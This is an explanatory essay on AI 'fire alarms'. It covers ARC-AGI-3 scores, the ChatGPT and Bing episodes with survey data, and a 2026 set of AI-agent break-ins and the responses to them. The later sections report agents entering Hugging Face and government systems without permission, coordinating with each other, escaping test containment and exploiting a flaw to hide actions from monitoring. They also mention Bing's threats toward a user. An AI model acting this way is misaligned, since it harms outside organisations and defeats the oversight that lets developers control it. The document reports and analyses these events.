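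Much smaller programs can get low or middling ARC scores with very little general intelligence. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half, on ARC puzzles alone. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. Neither program can hold a conversation or do a job, and both scored far below the best models.

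### ARC-AGI-3 and its two sets of scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to try actions, see what changes, work out the rules and plan a way to win. Each game has several levels, which get harder.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human player's number of actions by the machine's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the person needed 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine scores 1%. At launch, the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players.

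A score of 63% could therefore come from a machine that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or from one that matched the person on about two-thirds of the levels and failed the rest. The second is closer to what happens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

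The best model at launch scored 0.37%, and a revised report in April put the top score at 0.5%. Scores then rose very quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about three months later. The table shows what followed, with a column of scores for each of two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the game).

| Model | Date | Standard harness | With the provider's own context management |
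|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's results page lists only one score per model and doesn't identify the harness. The scores it lists for Argon and GPT-6.2 match the higher figures that Faisal reports, so Fable's 97.7% almost certainly belongs in the same column.

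The columns differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. If it works out what a lever does, it has to write that down clearly enough to use it on the next turn. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses older parts of a long session instead of dropping them.

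The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter also saved work, because the model didn't have to rediscover what it had already found out. On the games Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

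OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That is accurate for the Provider Adapter, but many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and admits that the site had made it too. A fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, both on the standard harness, or, more roughly, Astra's 99.9% with the 38.3% that OpenAI measured when it let Sol keep its reasoning. Either comparison shows a very large improvement in a few months.

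The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because it treats every model the same, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for judging what a system can do. The people who set the human standard kept their memories between moves, and anyone who pays to use Astra can have the adapter's features. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly rules out software written for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and no model has done so yet.

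A model's score can depend heavily on whether it is tested with general settings or custom software. In an early test with researchers from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with custom, handwritten software, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had solved the first game, and the model had carried out their solution.

### Whether Astra's score is a sign of AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that. Their rules never change, chance plays no part, and each has a fixed goal, whereas a new employee may have to deal with vague instructions and customers who change their minds.

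With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient, because a machine might need far more exploration even in games it could finish. The median is an easier standard than the one ARC Prize described at launch, but the result still removes a reason to think that machines learn much less from each experience than people do.

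The selection argument applies differently to ARC-AGI-3 than to chess. Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes software and solves research problems in mathematics, so nobody can dismiss it as a machine built to play these games. Its developers could still have trained it on many similar games, which would raise its score more than its general ability.

There is some evidence that Claude Opus 5 was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic developed the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training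 on games of the same type, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning, and both explanations may be partly true.

The 2026 contest gives another reason for caution, because the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% with a system built for the contest and running offline. Commercial models were tested under different conditions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a purpose-built system can evidently do well at these games. That makes a high score more likely even if AGI is far away, so in the worked example's terms, *p* for ARC-AGI-3 is probably well above 10%. It is probably also well below the 60% that suits Deep Blue, because one general model did so well. If *p* were 30%, a forecaster would raise their estimate from 10% to 25%.

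ARC Prize's earlier statements make it a good test of the complaint about moving goalposts. When it launched its contest in 2024, ARC Prize argued that regulators were considering obstacles to AI research "under the wrong assumption that AGI is imminent". The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quotes ARC Prize as saying in 2025 that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". Closing the gap does not prove that AGI has arrived, since a system may meet one requirement and fail others. But anyone who took the unsolved benchmark as evidence that AGI was not imminent should be less confident of that now.

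ARC Prize has mostly kept to its own rules. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and Chollet's 2024 criterion allowed for new tests. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, will test whether machines can invent new ideas. Chollet's criterion could be hard to apply to that test, because it was about tasks that ordinary people find easy. If most people can't do the new tasks either, a machine's failure will no longer show that it lacks an ability people have.

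Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, claims that the benchmark can predict what AI will soon be able to do. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports him saying that AI beat the first version when reasoning models appeared, and the second in late 2025, when models became able to do long programming tasks by themselves. These are only two cases, and in both the score rose at about the same time as the ability, so the scores confirmed the change more than they predicted it. The versions have also lasted less and less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, while a model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release.

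The Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI moved earlier between July and October 2026. Astra's scores may have contributed, but forecasters were also reacting to other news, including AI agents that had broken into computer networks.

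## ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a public warning

Few people outside AI research follow ARC-AGI scores, but ChatGPT was famous within weeks. OpenAI released the chatbot to the public for free on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. GPT-4, a much stronger model, came out on 14 March 2023. Millions of people had their first sensible conversation with a machine that winter, and they knew many others were doing the same. This gave ChatGPT a better chance of creating common knowledge than any benchmark result has had. But a useful fire alarm must also leave enough time to respond, be hard to dispute and trigger an action people have agreed on in advance.

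Insiders had already tried to raise an alarm without the public. In April 2022, after a week of impressive papers on language models and robots, a forum post titled *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who worry about AI.) One reader objected that the post contained no plan. Another feared that a successful alarm would push governments into hasty, badly designed rules. The author withdrew the call within days and apologised for it.

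### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

The next call came ten months later and concerned Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft had announced the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, on 7 February 2023 as part of a new version of its search engine. Testers soon posted strange conversations with it. In one that Fortune (2023) described, the chatbot gave the date as 12 February 2023, then insisted that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. It told a student who had published its secret instructions that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. It also told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

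*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that the chatbot already had human-level intelligence and that Microsoft had not intended its childish, emotional character. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which the author took as a sign that the company had no better way to control the system. The author knew that panicking while everyone else was calm was socially risky, but hoped to start a "respectability cascade". This is much like the gradual process Grace had described, in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

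Some readers denied that this was an alarm. One argued that Bing performed about as well as anyone should have expected from GPT-4, and that older models could play equally menacing characters. This reader wrote that Bing was scary "in expected ways" and that nobody could use it to explain to an outsider why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Another reader answered that the alarm had been ringing for years and that many people finally heard it because of Bing.

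Their disagreement is partly about whose beliefs matter. A specialist who had expected GPT-4 learned little from Bing, but most people had not expected anything like it. One reader with no background in computing had vaguely assumed that the most dramatic changes were about thirty years away. ChatGPT made that reader expect them within the decade, and Bing shortened the estimate to five years. In *AI #1*, his roundup of that week's news, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also noticed that people who had not been alarmed earlier had become so.

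Others found the chatbot funny. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that it might be "one of the most hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" so far (Willison (2023), in *Bing*). A LessWrong reader tested whether Bing could pass on secret messages by asking it to hide the word "potato" in an explanation of how aeroplanes work. The first letters of its sentences were supposed to spell the word backwards, but it listed them as A, T, O, P and T, and attributed the O to a sentence beginning with "The".

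Bing also shows how much an alarm depends on publicity. Mollman (2023) reported in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, had upset users in earlier tests. When one of them threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen, according to the conversation in *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a copy of Wikipedia's article. Hardly anyone listened for months, and the behaviour became news only when journalists and thousands of testers saw it in the same week.

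### What researchers and the public believed

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published AI researchers four times about "high-level machine intelligence". Machines reach this level when they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Each researcher's answers pair three dates with the probability that machines will reach this level by then. The team fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

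| Date of survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The first three dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 figure as 2059 and later corrected its calculation. The last date comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026.

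In the six years before ChatGPT, the forecast date moved by one year, even though GPT-3 came out in that time. A separate survey from late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060. The date then moved by 13 years in a single year. The wording of the questions does not explain the change. In 2023, half the researchers gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The others gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. Even the longer of these was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years, which combined both kinds of question. AI Impacts also invited researchers from more conferences and journals in 2023, but found that this made no notable difference.

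The forecast dates are much less reliable than the change in them. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 2023 forecast was 2116. Forecasts for particular tasks, such as writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move.

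The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power in both 2022 and autumn 2023, and a 10% chance in December 2024. The doubling of the median probably overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Only 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the sample probably included too few from the leading companies because those companies now publish less.

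Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. These are the figures from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
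| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew ran the 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey at the start of August, so the 14-point rise took less than eight months. Concern about AI rose without a big disaster, and it has stayed high for three years. This runs against an argument one reader had made in the discussion of the withdrawn alarm of April 2022, that the public turns against a technology only after a big disaster.

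The total has been stable since 2023, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

Pew's question does not measure fear of a catastrophe. Many people are worried about work, and in June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A single poll from 2025 cannot show how many of them had started to think so in 2023.

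### Two letters, a resignation and a summit

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, and the institute eventually counted more than 30,000 signatures.

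No pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In December, Google announced Gemini and said its largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

Experts criticized the letter for different reasons. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly against a pause. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, objected that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and neglected the harm companies were already doing with AI. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

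On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make modern AI possible, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. He thought companies should not build larger systems until they knew whether they could control them, but he made no formal demand, and Google and its competitors kept building them.

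On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to any specific action. People who disagreed about a pause could all agree to the statement, which probably helps explain why it attracted company leaders who had not signed the March letter.

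Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the same three company heads six days earlier, and on 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety. It took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on research and to meet again, but accepted no limit on the systems companies could build. Several governments and companies, though not China's, also made a legally non-binding agreement that states should help test new models before release.

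The summit did produce some lasting institutions. Britain set up a body to test advanced models, and Bengio led an international report on the scientific evidence. The first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain" and said its contributors still disagreed about the technology's capabilities and risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again described disagreement over how far and how fast those capabilities would advance.

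Governments took stronger measures outside Bletchley. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2023 the European Union's negotiators agreed on the AI Act, a binding law. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, so ChatGPT was not its cause, but the agreed version added duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

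### Whether the systems or the experts changed people's minds

The surveys cannot fully separate the effect of the new systems from the effect of the people who warned about them, because both 2023 surveys came after Bing, GPT-4, Hinton's resignation and the two letters. But some details in the results are informative.

For AI researchers, the systems themselves probably mattered more than the letters. The extinction statement was about how dangerous AI might be, yet the median researcher's estimate of that danger was the same in autumn 2023 as in 2022. Researchers did change their estimate of the date, which depends on what machines can do, and they could judge that by using GPT-4. Hinton's change of mind fits this account, because he said the latest language models had persuaded him. The letters may still have made researchers pay more attention to dates.

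Most of the public had no such experience. Pew found in July 2023 that 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. If users had started with the same views as everyone else, 62% of them were not already more concerned than excited. Even if using ChatGPT had changed all of their minds, the national figure would have risen by only 11 points (62% of 18%), but it rose by 14. Concern also rose by 16 points among people over 65 and by 13 among those under 30, although young adults use chatbots more. Some of the rise must therefore have come from what people read and heard, including news of the systems and warnings from experts.

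Experts had warned about AI for years with little effect on the public. In 2015 Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed an open letter on AI safety, and in 2021 and 2022 Pew still found fewer than four in ten Americans more concerned than excited. The warnings of 2023 came when people could see for themselves a machine doing something they had thought impossible. The machine alone would not have led many of them to think about extinction, since a chatbot that makes simple mistakes, such as getting the date wrong, does not seem able to kill anyone. It seems likely that ChatGPT made people listen and that experts such as Hinton then influenced what they feared.

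A better test would ask the same people for their views before and after they used a chatbot, and before and after they heard an expert. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are already too worried to show how a speaker would affect the general public. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe loss of power at about 50% on average before the event began.

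### Lead time, dispute and a plan

ChatGPT gave people time to act, at least by the researchers' forecasts. In autumn 2023 they put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. If the danger arrives with such machines, governments probably had decades, but there was a 10% chance they had about four years. Four years is enough to pass a law but leaves little time to enforce it. A less capable system could be dangerous sooner.

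ChatGPT did not give the public a warning that was hard to dispute. It could clearly hold a conversation, but people argued about what this meant. Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, while LeCun called the idea that AI might threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Researchers knew that they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much their views on the date of high-level machine intelligence differed from the typical AI researcher's, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. Researchers also disagreed about whether progress should be faster or slower, though most wanted more research on reducing the risks. Yudkowsky had predicted something close to this disagreement for every milestone short of AGI.

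No one had agreed beforehand on what to do when such a system appeared, either. The March letter proposed a pause only afterward, when companies were already competing over chatbots and had the most to lose by stopping. The people who signed it also could not make companies comply.

One can still argue that the events of 2023 did the main job of an alarm, which is to make concern respectable. A year earlier, someone calling for an alarm in a forum post had apologised for doing so. By the end of 2023, the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, and 28 governments had signed a declaration about catastrophic harm. Yudkowsky had expected prominent heads of laboratories to go on dismissing the danger. LeCun did, but Altman and others did not. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction than it seems, because Altman had written about the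 danger to humanity years before ChatGPT. The change was greater among politicians, few of whom had previously discussed the danger in public.

The case against calling ChatGPT an alarm is that companies invested heavily in AI after its release. Microsoft put a reported ten billion dollars into OpenAI in January 2023, and Amazon and Google later agreed to invest billions in Anthropic. The chipmaker Nvidia briefly reached a market value of a trillion dollars on 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out. *Code Red*, Neuron Makers' history of these months, dates the end of cautious AI deployment to this period. Some of this investment would have happened anyway, but Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT's popularity rushed Google, Baidu and Microsoft into releasing their own chatbots.

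Both accounts are partly right. Talk of catastrophe became respectable, but a company that slowed down or stopped alone would still have lost ground to its competitors. If Grace is right, action will gradually follow concern, and the duties in the AI Act are some evidence for this. But none of the leading companies paused in 2023, and it was 2026 before some of their heads called for a slower pace.

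ChatGPT did work as an alarm for Google's search business. Google's managers could all see a popular rival and already knew that losing users would be bad. They also had the authority to act and a language model that the company had hesitated to release. They declared a "code red" within weeks, and Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out.

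## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 as a warning

The release of ChatGPT demonstrated AI's skill. In 2026 AI systems also did harm, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves) entered real organisations' computer systems without permission while their developers were testing or training them. If harm makes decision-makers act when skill alone does not, their response to these incidents should show it.

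The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a website where researchers and companies share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and copied four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that 1,206 agents meant to work separately had exchanged messages, and that more than 700 of them took part in the attack.

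Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during tests going back to April. In June, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Other OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions while gathering information from US federal websites. In one incident, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

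The known damage was small, but there were many incidents. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### From the first measurements to November

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's agents start entering outside systems during tests | Incident, not yet public |
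| April and May | The UK AI Security Institute publishes results on AI hacking | Public measurement |
| June | The US government restricts access to Anthropic's models for a time | Government order |
| June | OpenAI's agents enter the Medicare portal | Incident, not yet public |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | Disclosure |
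| July | More than 1,300 AI company employees sign a letter about the pace of AI | Appeal |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports its own incidents | Disclosure |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | Company decision |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace | Appeal |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a second pause | Company decision |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Agreement to talk |
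| 29 September | Six technology executives sign an accord with President Trump | Voluntary promise |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | Company decision |
| 4 October | Trump sets up a task force on AI | Request for advice |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Election |
| 19 November | Trump opposes global AI rules at a summit in China | Refusal |

### How much warning there was

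The first public signal was a May report from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.2 months.

The institute's first results came about three months before the Hugging Face break-in (87 days, counting from the middle of April). If hacking ability was also doubling every 4.2 months, it grew by about 64% in that time (2<sup>3/4.2</sup> ≈ 1.64). Even someone who took the April results seriously would have been preparing for weaker systems than the ones OpenAI was testing in July.

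Three months was long enough for a company to check whether its agents could escape their test environments, but far too short for a legislature to pass a law. Three months is also the longest estimate of the warning time. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in the same month as the institute's first results, so those results gave little or no warning of them.

OpenAI's staff had more specific warnings. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company's agents first found a way onto the internet in May, six to ten weeks before the break-in. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, six days before the break-in, but the responding team did not realise that agents were communicating with one another. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety researcher counts three alarm bells that the company failed to respond to adequately.

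Everyone in the room could see the smoke in the smoke experiment, but in this case people outside OpenAI could see only the institute's general results, and people inside did not understand the signs they had. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. By then Hugging Face had announced a break-in, although it did not know at first who was behind it.

### The effect of late disclosure

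The Hugging Face attack became public quickly, but most of the other incidents did not, and people cannot be alarmed by events they have not heard of.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents enter three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's agents submit visa applications | May to August | By mid-October | Roughly one to five months |
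| OpenAI's agents enter the Medicare portal | June | September | About three months |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | Eight to ten days |
| An OpenAI model gains internet access during training | About 20 September | 25 September | About five days |

Because of these delays, other companies probably missed a chance to prepare. According to the former OpenAI researcher, Anthropic and Meta discovered their own hacking incidents only after OpenAI's became public. OpenAI's disclosure thus led them to search their records. If a company had found and published an incident in April or June, its competitors might have searched before July, and OpenAI might have looked harder at what its agents had been doing since May.

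Politicians were also working with incomplete information. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). At the time, the public knew of only one company's accident. At least two more sets of incidents had already happened, including one at a different company, and knowing about them would have made it harder to call the July attack a single mistake.

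The delay came partly from companies failing to notice incidents and partly from their choosing not to disclose them. In the Hugging Face case, almost all of the delay came before detection, because OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after it detected the activity and told the public a day later. But the former researcher writes that OpenAI kept quiet about another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked. He also mentions an allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that it pressured employees to limit an investigation of that incident. A law requiring companies to report incidents would help with disclosure, but it would do little about unnoticed incidents unless it also required companies to monitor their agents.

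### A warning shot or a badly run test

Many people saw the July break-in as the warning shot they had been expecting. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, used those words in WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). He wanted companies to stop making models smarter, which he thought would need global cooperation. Yoshua Bengio called the break-in a "wake-up call". Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the BBC it was an alarm signal for the industry and that such attacks would become some of the most common. OpenAI itself described the break-in as a warning shot in August.

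The case for this view is that the harm was real but limited, and came from agents doing something nobody had asked them to do. The Los Angeles Times column *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026) argued for a pause on these grounds and compared AI with aircraft and medicines, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before selling them. One expert it quoted, Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, said the models were already "basically nation-state-level hackers".

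Sceptics blamed the people who ran the test. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, pointed out that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and carried on after the warning signs. The computer scientist John Thickstun told WTOP News that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors take stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful. He also noted that models that can attack computer systems can help defend them.

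Two writers object to the word "rogue". Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that OpenAI does not seem to have barred its agents from entering outside servers, so what they did was unexpected but not forbidden. Mouzouni (2026), in *The "Rogue AI" Fallacy*, thinks agents obey too well. He compares them to an intern who is told to ace a test and finds the answer key on someone else's server.

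Thickstun is right that OpenAI had a motive to make its models sound impressive, but Hugging Face, the victim, took the attack just as seriously, and METR's staff investigated it independently. The complaint about the test is stronger, because OpenAI had asked its agents to attack difficult targets and had loosened their safeguards, which makes it less surprising that they attacked something.

That explanation fits the later cases less well. The agents on the federal websites were collecting information, not taking a hacking test. Several companies also made mistakes in containing their agents, which suggests a common weakness rather than one careless team. As Mouzouni acknowledges, his account is still compatible with serious danger. An agent that carries out an instruction by any available means can do a great deal of damage without rebelling.

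The incidents are much weaker evidence about AGI, because a system can be good at hacking and poor at most other mental work. The UK institute's results had already shown that leading models were good at hacking, so the main news for anyone who had read them was that companies could not reliably contain the models and might take days or months to notice a failure. The only detail relevant to generality is that the agents kept working for days and divided up tasks without human direction, which is some evidence of progress in long-term planning.

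### What the companies did

The laboratories responded faster than anyone else. OpenAI halted some of its work after the July disclosure. On 18 August it reported a two-week pause in training its latest models for release, and according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

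OpenAI paused training again in September, after one of its models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered its most capable models. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October.

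During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported flaws from a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this.

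None of the leading companies paused after ChatGPT, so the harm from the break-ins seems to have influenced them more than ChatGPT's skill did. But the pauses were like a factory's shutdown to repair a machine after an accident. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when it had fixed enough. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had new models near the top of the ARC-AGI-3 results.

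Some people in the industry wanted more than repairs. In the July letter, which the former OpenAI researcher's non-profit helped to organise, they asked for an option to manage the pace of advanced AI development worldwide. Their request was more modest than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, but it came from people who worked at AI companies.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down alone. Outside evaluators could still shorten the delays in disclosure, because they would make it harder for a company to keep an incident quiet.

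### What governments did

The American government acted before the break-in. In June Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. That month the government also ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds, though it later lifted the restrictions. These measures came weeks after the UK institute's results and before the public knew of any of the incidents described here. The timing does not prove that the results led to the measures, but it does show that the government was able to act without known harm.

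After the disclosures, the government mostly asked for promises and advice. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no court can enforce them.

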